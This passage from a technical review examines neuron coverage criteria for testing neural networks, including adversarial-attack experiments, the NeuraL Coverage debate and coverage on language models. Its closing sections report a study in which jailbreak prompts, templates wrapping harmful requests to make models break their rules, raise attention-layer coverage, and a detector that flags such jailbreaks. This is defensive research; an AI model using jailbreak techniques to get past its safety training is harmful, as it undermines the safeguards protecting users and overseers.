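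The size of the change probably explains part of this. With a large λ, CW hardly penalises large changes, so it can distort the image freely. PGD has a hard limit on the size of the change, and more than half of its naturalness results were not statistically significant. Harel-Canada and colleagues also attribute that to the limit, but they do not compare high-coverage and low-coverage images that are equally far from their originals.

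The scores have problems too. InceptionV3's last pooling layer has 2,048 features, and 100 images are very few for estimating how that many features vary together. The Inception Score also rises when the images are spread across more classes, so it partly measures the same thing as evenness.

Harel-Canada and colleagues repeated the analysis on tests from DeepXplore and DeepTest, in case their own method had caused the problem. None of the correlations for DeepXplore met their standard, and only the one for evenness did for DeepTest. Many of the images from these tools were driving scenes turned completely white but still labeled with the original steering angle, which no driver could have worked out from the picture.

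### A suite full of eights

A proposed explanation for the third outcome is that an attack can easily raise coverage by making every image resemble one class, if images of that class naturally activate more neurons than others. *NCCR* (2025) similarly observes that images of one class produce very similar outputs on the same neurons, and therefore calls blindly increasing neuron coverage unreasonable.

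To test the mechanism, Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the coverage of 100 images of each digit at ten thresholds and ranked the digits. The digit 8 had the highest coverage (average rank 2.1) and 6 had the lowest (8.6). They then ran the modified attack on 30 correctly classified images of each digit. Coverage rose by about 40%, to 0.34, and the network labelled 45% of all the images as 8. Sixes, ones and nines were among the rarest predictions.

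The paper gives the evenness of this suite as 0.26, which can't be right. If 45% of the predictions are eights, evenness can't be lower than 0.30, its value when all the other predictions share a single class. The thesis gives 0.74 for the same suite, so the paper's figure is apparently 1 minus the correct one. An evenness of 0.74 still means the predictions are skewed, but much less than 0.26 would suggest.

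The demonstration also uses only one test suite, and the correlations don't support it in general. Averaged over the networks, the correlation between coverage and evenness is positive for both attacks at every threshold, from 0.01 to 0.35. The thesis concedes that this was its most favourable finding for neuron coverage.

But a positive correlation with evenness is only weak evidence in favor of neuron coverage, because the suites start out balanced and an attack that changes no predictions leaves evenness close to 1. On FCNet10 under CW, the correlations with defects found at the four thresholds are −0.67, 0.76, 0.75 and 0.04, while those with evenness are 0.77, −0.70, −0.76 and −0.02, similar in size but opposite in sign. Several other networks show the same pattern. Measuring evenness over only the misclassified images would have separated the spread of the errors from their number.

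### A bad target or a bad measure?

Harel-Canada and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in their title. They describe their result as a lack of correlation, say they aren't claiming that neuron coverage is useless, and mainly want to warn against using it as the objective when generating tests.

When an optimiser forces coverage upwards, coverage may lose whatever connection it had with good testing. The λ series is evidence against forcing it in this way, but coverage could still be a useful measure of test suites that nobody has tuned to score well. Chen and colleagues' randomly mixed suites are better evidence on that question, and they did not support neuron coverage either.

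The diversity term is also an imperfect proxy for neuron coverage. Neuron coverage is measured over a whole test suite, while the diversity term works on one image at a time and pushes each towards activating every neuron at once. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe this danger themselves, using the example of a driving network with one neuron for vehicles and one for stop signs. A single picture with both satisfies neuron coverage, leaving scenes with only one of them, or neither, untested. Two separate pictures, one of a vehicle and one of a stop sign, would satisfy it equally well, but the diversity term favours the single picture with both. A term that rewarded each image for activating neurons the rest of the suite had missed might have produced more varied tests.

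The study measures only neuron coverage, and the competition argument doesn't necessarily apply to other criteria. Criteria that count activations outside the training range might conflict less with an attack, since some attacks already push activations there. A single crowded image can't satisfy k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC).

*NPC* (2022) used Harel-Canada and colleagues' tool to generate test suites for four image classifiers, then measured other criteria on them. The average correlation between KMNC and evenness was −0.27 with 100 images per suite and 0.53 with 500. The correlation between neuron coverage and evenness was near zero with 100 images and exactly zero on every network with 500, probably because neuron coverage no longer varied from suite to suite.

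The paper's own criterion, structure-based neuron path coverage, had the highest correlations, at 0.61 and 0.87. It finds the neurons that contribute most to each decision, groups the resulting paths within each class, and counts how many groups a suite covers. A suite whose predictions span more classes will therefore cover more groups almost automatically, so a high correlation with evenness is expected. The tool still rewarded even activations, so the experiment did not maximise KMNC or path coverage.

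### Training for coverage

*Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers* (Piat, Fadili and Jurie, 2023) examines neuron coverage from the defender's side. Some researchers suspect that adversarial examples exploit parts of a network that training left unused. If so, training a network to use more of its neurons should make it more robust, and an attack that steers towards little-used activations should be effective.

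They measure coverage neuron by neuron, over a batch of inputs. If a_i is the distribution of neuron i's values over the batch and l_i and u_i are the ends of its range, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a_i) = -KL\big(U(l_i,u_i),\, a_i\big),$$

and the network's coverage is the average over all neurons. The score is highest when each neuron uses its whole range equally often. This is close in spirit to KMNC but smooth, so a gradient method can increase it. It also takes each neuron's value before the activation function, so neurons that are off still have a gradient. One weakness is that the ranges come from the network's random starting weights, and training may move the activations somewhere else.

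Piat and colleagues then added this score, with a weight ν of 100, to ordinary training and to several attacks. They trained more networks on the examples from those attacks. They also ran an attack that maximised coverage and ignored the loss. The table shows some of their results as percentages of images classified correctly, for house numbers (SVHN), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. "Cov." stands for coverage.

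| Dataset | Training | No attack | Cov. only | PGD | PGD + cov. | CW | CW + cov. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | ordinary | 95 | 92 | 24 | 90 | 27 | 71 |
| | with coverage | 95 | 76 | 47 | 81 | 35 | 46 |
| | on PGD examples | 93 | 93 | 88 | 92 | 90 | 92 |
| | on PGD + cov. examples | 94 | 94 | 65 | 92 | 70 | 88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 93 | 91 | 7 | 88 | 9 | 59 |
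| | with coverage | 92 | 77 | 18 | 74 | 9 | 29 |
| | on PGD examples | 86 | 83 | 91 | 84 | 90 | 86 |
| | on PGD + cov. examples | 92 | 92 | 54 | 90 | 69 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 82 | 81 | 13 | 79 | 14 | 57 |
| | with coverage | 81 | 58 | 28 | 73 | 14 | 24 |
| | on PGD examples | 79 | 82 | 71 | 81 | 74 | 78 |
| | on PGD + cov. examples | 77 | 84 | 34 | 80 | 41 | 72 |

The coverage-only attack, which searches for unused activations, lowered the ordinary networks' accuracy by only one to three points, while PGD lowered it by around 70 or more. Adding coverage to PGD made it almost harmless. Coverage competed with the attack for the budget, as in Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiment, but the effect was much stronger. This is direct evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are mostly due to unused neurons, although Piat and colleagues don't report how much the attack raised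 coverage.

Training with coverage roughly doubled accuracy under PGD on all three datasets compared with ordinary training, but PGD training did far better. Coverage training also helped against CW on SVHN, but made no difference on the other two datasets. When training helps against one gradient-based attack but not another, it may have made the gradient harder to follow without making the network more robust.

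Piat and colleagues write that coverage training improved slightly on ordinary training in every measure of adversarial robustness, but their tables contradict this. Against the coverage-only attack, accuracy was 14 to 23 points lower after coverage training than after ordinary training, and against CW with coverage it was 25 to 33 points lower.

Combining the two defences also failed. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on PGD examples classified 71% of images correctly under PGD, compared with 34% for one trained on PGD examples with added coverage. The coverage term makes the attack nearly harmless, so these examples are probably too easy to make the network much more robust to a real attack.

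Some of the high figures should be treated with caution. On Fashion-MNIST, the network trained on PGD examples was more accurate under PGD (91%) than on unaltered images (86%). A competent attacker could always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack should never be higher. The paper also doesn't state the value of ε or report repeated runs.

Piat and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is not a relevant metric for "quantifying or enhancing" robustness. Their experiments address only whether it can enhance robustness. To show that it can't quantify robustness, they would have needed to compare the coverage of more and less robust networks, and they report no coverage values. Pavlitskaya and colleagues made this comparison for their person detectors. Most of the retrained detectors had lower neuron coverage than the original and some had higher, but neither a decrease nor an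 increase consistently matched the robustness they measured.

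## NeuraL Coverage: measuring the spread of a whole layer

Most of the criteria described so far record whether each neuron reached some state, such as a threshold or a section of its range. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) instead proposed NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely a layer's activations spread over a test suite and how strongly its neurons vary together. The capital L stands for "layer". They presented NLC in 2023 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, and another group presented a detailed critique there in 2026.

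### Eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues started from eight requirements. Four concern what a criterion should measure: exact activations rather than on-off states, correlations between the neurons in a layer, the distribution of the layer's outputs, and the density of that distribution, because unusual behaviour lies where outputs are sparse. Another is that the criterion can draw on the training data. The remaining three are practical. Graphics processors should be able to compute the criterion as matrix operations, each new test should add only a small, fixed amount of computation, and the tester shouldn't have to choose any settings.

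To show why distributions matter, Yuan and colleagues trained three models with an identical two-neuron layer, one to generate random digits, one to generate a requested digit, and one to classify digits. They plotted the two neurons' activations against each other. In two of the models the points formed a separate group for each digit, while in the other they formed one mixed cloud. The neurons' ranges could still be the same, so criteria based on each neuron's range can't detect this difference.

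NLC's designers judge it to be the only criterion that meets all eight requirements. This is weak evidence in its favour, because they also wrote the requirements. The list also leaves out three properties that programmers take for granted in code coverage. These properties are the main focus of the 2026 critique.

### The formula on the two-pixel network

A neuron's variance is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. NLC averages the absolute covariances within each layer and adds up the layers:

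$$NLC(T) = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} \big|\mathrm{cov}(a_i, a_j)\big|,$$

where m_l is the number of neurons in layer l and a_i is the activation of its neuron i over the test suite T. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance.

In the two-pixel network, the images (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) produce the hidden activations (0.5, 0.2, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.2). The neuron h1 doesn't vary at all. Both h2 and h3 lie 0.1 above or below their mean of 0.1, in opposite directions, which gives the covariance matrix

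$$\Sigma = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 & -0.01 \\ 0 & -0.01 & 0.01 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The absolute values add up to 0.04, and dividing by 9 gives 0.0044 for the hidden layer.

Adding the adversarial image (0.58, 0.42) would lower the sum from 0.04 to 0.032, because its activations lie between those of the other two images. To stop the score from falling, Yuan and colleagues update it only when a new input raises it, so this image leaves NLC unchanged even though the network misclassifies it. In their fourth requirement, they single out regions of low density as important. The gap between two groups of activations is such a region, but inputs that fall there usually reduce the variance.

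### Noisy copies and missing classes

No one knows the true coverage of a test suite, so Yuan and colleagues built suites that they thought any good criterion should rank in a particular order. They compared a full test set with two sets made by adding faint random noise to only 100 of its images. One was the same size as the full set and the other was ten times as large. For an LSTM that classifies film reviews, they shuffled the words of 100 reviews instead. The table gives the increase in NLC beyond the value for the training data.

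| Network | Data | Full test set | Copies of 100 inputs, ten times the size | Copies of 100 inputs, same size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| | ImageNet | 6,006 | 113 | 11 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 404 | 0.004 | 0 |
| | ImageNet | 20,328 | 414 | 50 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| | ImageNet | 10,694 | 757 | 86 |
| LSTM | film reviews | 1,280 | 133 | 11 |

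NLC ranked the full test set highest every time. Most of the older criteria gave the top score to the largest set, although it contained only noisy copies.

An experiment with BigGAN, a network that generates images of a requested class, separates variety from size more clearly. With 32,000 random inputs spread over all the CIFAR-10 classes, NLC was 1,052. Keeping only a tenth of the inputs in every class reduced it to 654, but keeping only half of the classes reduced it to 281, even though the second suite had five times as many inputs as the first. The older criteria mostly ranked the suites by size. NLC avoids this because it is built from averages, which don't grow merely because there are more inputs.

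### Adversarial images and a harmless control

Yuan and colleagues also expected adversarial examples to score higher than ordinary test images. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with PGD and CW, starting from training images so that the examples would depict nothing new. More than 98% of the attacks succeeded. As a control, they used both attacks to perturb 1,000 test images without changing the networks' predictions. They expected these images to score above zero but below the 10,000 unaltered test images.

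| Network | Unaltered test images | CW examples | PGD examples | Harmless CW changes | Harmless PGD changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 22.9 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| VGG16 | 403.9 | 931.0 | 4,749.1 | 36.21 | 48.35 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 13.6 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

NLC gave the expected order in every case. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) also ranked the adversarial examples above the test images, but it failed the control. On ResNet50, the 1,000 harmless CW images raised SNAC by 2.3 percentage points, while the 10,000 unaltered images didn't raise it.

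This comes close to the control that *DeepGauge* lacked, and the result favours NLC. But Yuan and colleagues don't report the size of the harmless changes, which they may have had to make smaller to keep the answers the same.

The table suggests that the size of the perturbation affects the score. Nearly all the examples from both attacks fool the network, yet the PGD examples score between 5 and 15 times as high as the CW examples. SNAC showed a similar gap between BIM-A and BIM-B in Kim and colleagues' earlier experiment.

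### When another test lowers the score

Jinhan Kim, Nargiz Humbatova and three colleagues published their objections in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Kim and a co-author, Shin Yoo, had helped devise surprise adequacy, a rival approach that Yuan and colleagues had criticised for rewarding dissimilarity to the training data instead of variety. The critics therefore have a stake in the dispute, but anyone can check their main objections with a few lines of arithmetic.

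They argue that a coverage criterion should be monotonic (adding tests never lowers coverage), independent of test order, and bounded, so that a tester knows how much remains to be covered. Code coverage has all three properties.

| Criterion | Never falls when tests are added | Independent of order | Known maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement coverage | yes | yes | yes |
| Neuron coverage, KMNC, SNAC | yes | yes | yes |
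| Surprise coverage with a fixed upper bound | yes | yes | yes |
| NLC formula alone | no | yes | no |
| NLC, updated only when it rises | only if the new tests run last | no | no |

In the critics' example, two tests produce activations of +10 and −10 in one neuron. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Two more tests produce +5 and −5, and the variance of all four activations is

$$\frac{100 + 100 + 25 + 25}{4} = 62.5 .$$

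The larger suite contains everything the smaller one did, plus two tests that might be interesting borderline cases, but it scores lower.

The update formula in the NLC paper shows when this happens. Suppose n tests have given a neuron a variance of σ², and a new activation lies at a distance d from their mean. The new variance is

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{n}{(n+1)^2}\,d^2 .$$

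Subtracting the old variance gives

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 - \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n+1}\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\,d^2 - \sigma^2\right),$$

which is negative whenever

$$d^2 < \frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2 .$$

With two tests and a variance of 100, a new test raises the score only if d² exceeds 150, so a second activation of +10 would lower the variance to 88.9. In a large suite, d has to exceed roughly one standard deviation. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, about 68% of new tests fall within that distance of the mean and lower its variance.

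Updating the score only when it rises stops these falls, but the result then depends on the order of the tests:

| Order of the four activations | Score after each test |
| --- | --- |
| +5, −5, +10, −10 | 0, 25, 38.9, 62.5 |
| +10, +5, −10, −5 | 0, 6.25, 72.2, 72.2 |
| +10, −10, +5, −5 | 0, 100, 100, 100 |

Reporting the highest variance that any subset of the tests reaches would restore both properties. But for a single neuron, this equals a quarter of the squared distance between the lowest and highest activations, so the score would depend only on the range, which is the kind of measure NLC was meant to replace. The critics think a continuous criterion based on volume might be both monotonic and independent of order, though possibly hard to compute.

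They measured the effect of order by shuffling each test set 20 times. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was 7.46% to 10.42%. Ren and colleagues also noticed this sensitivity to order when they tested a variant, NLC+, on language models.

A 10% shift couldn't reverse the comparison between real test sets and noisy copies, because the scores differ by a factor of nearly two or more. It could matter for BigGAN on ImageNet, where removing half the inputs from every class lowered NLC by only 8%. Yuan and colleagues ran each experiment five times but don't report how much NLC varied between runs.

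The critics' figures also cast doubt on one of the earlier results. Their standard errors imply a total NLC of about 2.8 for VGG16 on the CIFAR-10 test images, but Yuan and colleagues report an increase of 404 over the training data alone. Presumably the two groups used different settings, or a few extreme activations inflated the larger figure.

The critics also object that NLC has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, but they had already addressed this point in their original paper. They argue that a maximum may mean little, since the CIFAR-10 training images alone bring a ResNet to 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2. They advise testers to increase NLC as much as they can, and suggest that a stable variance means the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour.

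The update formula undermines that last suggestion. In a large suite, one test changes the variance by roughly (d² − σ²)/n, so the score changes less with each new test as n grows, whatever the tests contain. After 50,000 images, an activation ten standard deviations from the mean would raise a neuron's variance by only 0.2%.

TensorFuzz's distance test also depends on the order of inputs, although the critics write that they found no criterion other than NLC that falls short in this way. Suppose the activations of three inputs lie on a line, with neighbors 0.8 times the threshold distance apart. The fuzzer stores both end inputs if it starts with either of them, but only the middle one if it starts there.

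### What the sum leaves out

A covariance matrix describes the shape of a cloud of activations, but adding up its entries discards most of that information. The critics give two matrices for a layer of three neurons:

| Entry | Σ₁ | Σ₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of each neuron | 4 | 4 |
| Covariance of neurons 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance of neurons 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance of neurons 1 and 3 | 0 | 2 |

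Each covariance appears twice in its matrix, so the entries of both matrices add up to 16 and NLC gives them the same score. In Σ₁ the middle neuron varies with each of its neighbours, whereas in Σ₂ the outer two vary together and the middle one is uncorrelated with either. Taking absolute values also discards the sign of each correlation. Yuan and colleagues point out that two neurons in their digit classifier rise together for the digit 1 and move in opposite directions for the digit 9, but their formula can't distinguish these cases.

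The critics suggest using the determinant, which measures the volume of the cloud and is 56 for Σ₁ and 48 for Σ₂. They admit that it takes more computation and wouldn't solve the problems with order or the missing maximum. They don't mention that many real layers would score zero, because the determinant is zero if even one neuron never varies, as with h1 in the two-pixel example, or if the suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons.

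Adding the layers together also lets the last one dominate. The critics found that it contributed more than 89% of the total on every network and dataset they tried. The last layer appears to be the output layer, because Yuan and colleagues list 990 more neurons for ResNet50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten. If so, NLC mostly measures how widely the logits spread. That would help explain its strong response to PGD, which drives the logits apart to raise the loss.

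The NLC formula favours layers with large activations. Covariance grows with the square of the activations, so a layer whose activations are ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. Two networks that give identical outputs can therefore have very different NLC scores. For example, if we multiply the hidden activations of the two-pixel network by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, every output stays the same but the hidden layer's score rises from 0.0044 to 0.44.

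The other feature is the division by m². In a layer of uncorrelated neurons, only the m variances contribute to the sum, so the layer's score is its average variance divided by m. A ten-neuron output layer then counts 200 times as much as a 2,000-neuron hidden layer with the same average variance. The critics recommend reporting a separate score for each layer, though one test suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

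Covariance also can't show whether one neuron influences another, since two neurons may vary together only because an earlier neuron drives both. In 2023, Ji, Ma and colleagues addressed this in *CC* with causality-aware coverage, which measures how many new causal relations between neurons a test suite provides. Ji's doctoral thesis, *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), describes the network as a causal graph whose links the method infers from data, using statistical tests of whether neurons' activations are independent. Ji and colleagues report that the criterion outperformed earlier ones, with moderate overhead, on ordinary images, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs, which contain a hidden trigger planted during training. In Guo and colleagues' survey, only 4.2% of the criteria for ordinary feedforward networks concern the connections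 between neurons.

### Must adversarial test suites score higher?

The critics reject Yuan and colleagues' assumption that a suite that exposes more errors should have higher coverage. An example from ordinary software supports their view that a suite made up only of failing tests can leave most of a program, or of a network, untested. In the repaired braking function, the call brake(30, 0) crashes at the division and never reaches the later lines, while two harmless calls cover the whole program.

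The critics also dispute that the harmless perturbed images form a weak test suite. Those images lie closer to the boundary between classes, where a later version of the network might go wrong. To test this, the critics used mutation testing, in which programmers deliberately introduce faults into a program, such as replacing "and" with "or", and count how many of the faulty versions, called mutants, their tests detect, or "kill". The tool DeepCrime does the same for neural networks by imitating mistakes that developers make, such as a badly chosen training setting. The critics regard such artificial faults as the best substitute until there is a large collection of real ones.

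Of 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network, the harmless perturbed images killed 46 and the original test images killed 44. The critics present this as a counterexample to the ranking that Yuan and colleagues assumed, but it is weak because a difference of two mutants could easily be chance. The critics also seem to have perturbed the whole test set, while Yuan and colleagues perturbed 1,000 images and justified their ranking partly by the tenfold difference in size between the two sets.

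The critics' argument about variety is even weaker. They compared histograms of neuron activations and found that noisy copies of 100 well-chosen images gave almost the same average histogram as the full test set. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.00008, compared with 0.011 for copies of 100 images from a single cluster. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images came about as close, at 0.00006, which is to be expected because a small random sample usually has about the same average as the population it comes from. A close match therefore shows that the copies are representative, but not that they are as varied as 10,000 different photographs.

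If a suite that exposes more errors needn't have higher coverage, researchers need another way to judge a criterion. The critics propose building a series of suites, each containing the one before, and measuring how much a criterion's coverage changes with each addition. This avoids arguments about which suite is better, but each suite is also larger than the last, so the experiment would need a second series that grows by random additions for comparison. The critics also suggest comparing coverage with the number of real or artificial faults each suite exposes. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* did this for older criteria, but not for NLC, and found no consistent correlation.

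### NLC as a guide for generating tests

A fuzzer doesn't need a known maximum because it can stop when its time runs out. Its search is already partly random, so some dependence on order does little harm. The critics accept that NLC can be useful for fuzzing, and they call this part of the original study properly designed.

Yuan and colleagues started from 1,000 test images and ran the fuzzer for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours. In each round, the fuzzer picked an image and tried up to 50 random changes, such as rotating it, blurring it or changing its contrast. It kept the first changed image that passed a validity check on the size of the change and raised coverage under the chosen criterion. The table shows the results for ResNet50. FID measures how natural the images look (lower is better).

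| Feedback | CIFAR-10: errors / images kept | FID | ImageNet: errors / images kept | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, and no validity check | 4,730 / 10,000 | 186 | 6,448 / 10,000 | 132 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 177 | 3,309 / 4,157 | 99 |
| SNAC | 5 / 8 | 469 | 8 / 10 | 372 |
| TensorFuzz's distance test | 37 / 52 | 359 | 7,902 / 10,000 | 103 |
| Combinations of top neurons | 5,983 / 9,380 | 170 | 7,190 / 10,000 | 101 |
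| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 168 | 9,975 / 10,000 | 99 |

NLC found the most errors on both datasets. On ImageNet, the errors it found also spread over the most classes, 732 compared with 595 for random mutation.

The random baseline isn't a fair control because it skipped both the validity check and the coverage check. On ImageNet, the count of top-neuron combinations is a better control. Even 50,000 noisy copies of 100 images produced 50,000 different combinations, so this criterion accepts practically any valid mutant. Its FID of 101 was close to NLC's 99, which suggests that the more natural images come almost entirely from the validity check. But the validity check can't explain why NLC produced 9,975 errors and the combination count produced 7,190.

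That is better evidence for coverage feedback than most fuzzing studies offer, but the figures count errors only among the images that the fuzzer kept. A fuzzer guided by NLC may have discarded dozens of mutants for each one it kept, while a fuzzer that accepts nearly everything discards few. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many mutants each method tried, so the number of errors per test run is unknown. This comparison also includes no gradient-based attack. Because most of NLC comes from the output layer, a fuzzer that tracked only the spread of the logits might do just as well, but neither Yuan and colleagues nor the critics tried this.

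## Coverage criteria on language models

Nearly all the networks described so far take an image of fixed size and classify it in one pass. A language model takes a text of any length and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each neuron produces a separate activation for every token. Before measuring coverage, a tester has to decide which numbers inside the model count as neurons and how to combine each neuron's activations into one.

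### What counts as a neuron

Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar blocks. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and each block updates these lists in two layers. The attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its several attention heads gives every pair of tokens a weight that sets how much information passes from one token to the other. The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token separately, using the weighted sums and activation functions of an ordinary network.

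Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, counted nearly all of these numbers separately. For BERT and texts of up to 128 tokens, that gives 128 × 768 × 13, or about 1.28 million, numbers that represent tokens (the paper gives 0.1 million), plus another 2.4 million attention weights. Because every position has its own neurons, adding one word at the start of a sentence shifts all the later words onto different neurons and can raise coverage.

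They used this count to shrink test sets, keeping a sentence only if it raised coverage. This removed 64% of the sentences on average and raised the failure rate among the rest. They also trained a mask to ignore unimportant words and word pairs, but the mask hardly changed how many sentences they could remove. For one group of BERT tests, which swapped people's names, the reduction was 62.84% with or without the mask.

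Ren and colleagues instead treat a neuron as the same neuron at every position, much as one image filter scans a whole picture. They count the outputs of the attention heads, before and after the layer combines them, and the middle and final outputs of the feed-forward layer, but not the queries, keys and values from which a head computes its result. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) report separate scores for the outputs of the attention layers and the MLP layers in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*.

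Many transformer neurons can have negative outputs that still influence later layers, so Pei and colleagues' argument that an inactive neuron has no influence doesn't apply to one that merely stays below a threshold.

### One value from many tokens

The table shows three invented neurons and a text of five tokens. The threshold is 0.5, and each of the last four columns shows whether the text covers each neuron under one of four pooling rules.

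| Neuron | Activations | Any token | More than one token | Average | Last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | yes | no | no (0.2) | no |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 | yes | yes | yes (0.6) | no |
| C | 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.8 | yes | no | no (0.2) | yes |
| Coverage | | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Averaging and taking the last token give the same score here but cover different neurons. Ren and colleagues average over the input tokens. Zhou and colleagues take the last token of the query, because in the models they tested each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last one has access to the whole query. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses both of the other rules, but applies them to the tokens the model generates instead of those it reads.

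The any-token rule, which counts a neuron as covered if it exceeds the threshold on at least one token, saturates quickly. If a neuron has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold on each token, a 128-token text covers it with probability 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. On Meta's Llama-2-7B, Xie and colleagues measured 99.6% coverage under this rule and 77.6% when a neuron had to fire on more than a set number of tokens. They also described each attention head's output by its mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis, and divided the range of each statistic into sections. The same test set covered 8.9% of the sections for variance and 29.3% for kurtosis.

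Averaging has the opposite drawback of diluting anything that happens at only a few tokens. If a misspelling changes a neuron's activation at one token out of 40, the average moves by a fortieth of that change.

These choices make scores from different studies hard to compare. At a threshold of 0.25, Zhou and colleagues measured neuron coverage on the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 at 51% for the attention layers and 77% for the MLP layers, while Ren and colleagues measured 96.6%. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 99% in *RACC*, a study of safety testing. Pooling isn't the only cause of these differences, because the test texts also differed and Ren and colleagues had fine-tuned the model for particular tasks.

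### Ordinary queries and jailbreaks

Zhou and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules, for example by answering a request it was trained to refuse. They tested four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. They started each test suite with 1,500 ordinary queries and added 500 paraphrases of those queries, 500 plainly harmful requests, or 500 jailbreaks made from such requests. They also made a suite in which jailbreaks replaced 500 of the ordinary queries, so that its size stayed at 1,500.

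The table shows neuron coverage in the attention layers. The changes are percentages of the original score, so a rise of 18.9% on Llama-2 means coverage rose from 0.51 to about 0.61.

| Model | Threshold | Ordinary queries | Paraphrases added | Harmful requests added | Jailbreaks added | Jailbreaks as replacements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125M | 0.1 | 0.37 | +1.9% | +3.6% | +7.9% | +5.0% |
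| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.25 | 0.51 | +3.2% | +10.4% | +18.9% | +14.5% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.75 | 0.53 | +4.8% | +7.5% | +24.1% | +18.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 50 | 0.30 | +2.7% | +3.4% | +10.1% | +5.2% |

Jailbreaks raised coverage more than paraphrases did on every model, and the last column shows that suite size wasn't the reason. The effect nearly disappeared in the MLP layers, where replacing ordinary queries with jailbreaks changed neuron coverage by between −1.9% and +1.1%.

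The jailbreak templates, rather than the harmful subject matter, probably caused most of the rise in coverage. When plain harmful requests replaced ordinary queries, attention coverage rose by 4.0% on Llama-2 and fell on the other three models. The jailbreaks wrapped similar requests in templates. Zhou and colleagues didn't test harmless requests in equally unusual templates, so their results don't show whether coverage responds to the model's misbehaviour or only to the odd format. They acknowledge that unusual templates and instructions may explain part of the effect in OPT and Pythia, which had no safety training to bypass.

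Other criteria were less useful. The number of distinct combinations of top neurons rose by 33% on average for both paraphrases and jailbreaks, because almost every query produced a new combination and each addition enlarged the suite by a third. NeuraL Coverage (NLC) rose by 44% on average for jailbreaks and 3% for paraphrases, but the increase for jailbreaks ranged from 5% on Llama-2 to 109% on OPT.

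Zhou and colleagues also measured coverage while the models generated ten tokens. On the three larger models, the gap between jailbreaks and paraphrases narrowed as the answer grew longer, so the last token of the query was the best place to measure.

### Detection and test prioritisation

The jailbreak detector in the same study is a small neural network that takes as input the number of active neurons in each block's attention layer. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 2,500 ordinary queries and 2,500 jailbreaks, then tested it on two sets of ordinary queries and four sets of jailbreaks, including kinds absent from the training data.

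| Method | OPT-125M | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Pythia-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active-neuron counts | 95.2% | 93.9% | 91.7% |
| Clustering of internal activations | 57.7% | 76.8% | 45.0% |
| PARDEN, better of two versions | 45.4% | 67.6% | 38.4% |
| Perplexity filter, better of two versions | 45.7% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

PARDEN is an earlier detection method, and a perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The figures are averages over the six sets, so a detector that labeled every query a jailbreak would score 67%. Only the clustering method used the same training examples as the new detector, so the comparison with the other methods is uneven.

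The average accuracy of 93.6% is strong evidence that activation counts carry information about the kind of query, but not that they reveal when a model is breaking its rules. Accuracy was highest on OPT, which had no safety training, so the detector may mainly recognise how jailbreaks are written. The detector was also more accurate on two unfamiliar groups of prompts (93.5% to 100%) than on jailbreaks that end in an optimised string of characters (77% to 88.5%).

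False alarms would be a problem in practice. On Llama-2, the detector caught 97% of jailbreaks from the dataset used to train it and wrongly flagged 4.4% of ordinary queries. If one query in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the detector would raise about 45 false alarms for each jailbreak it caught.

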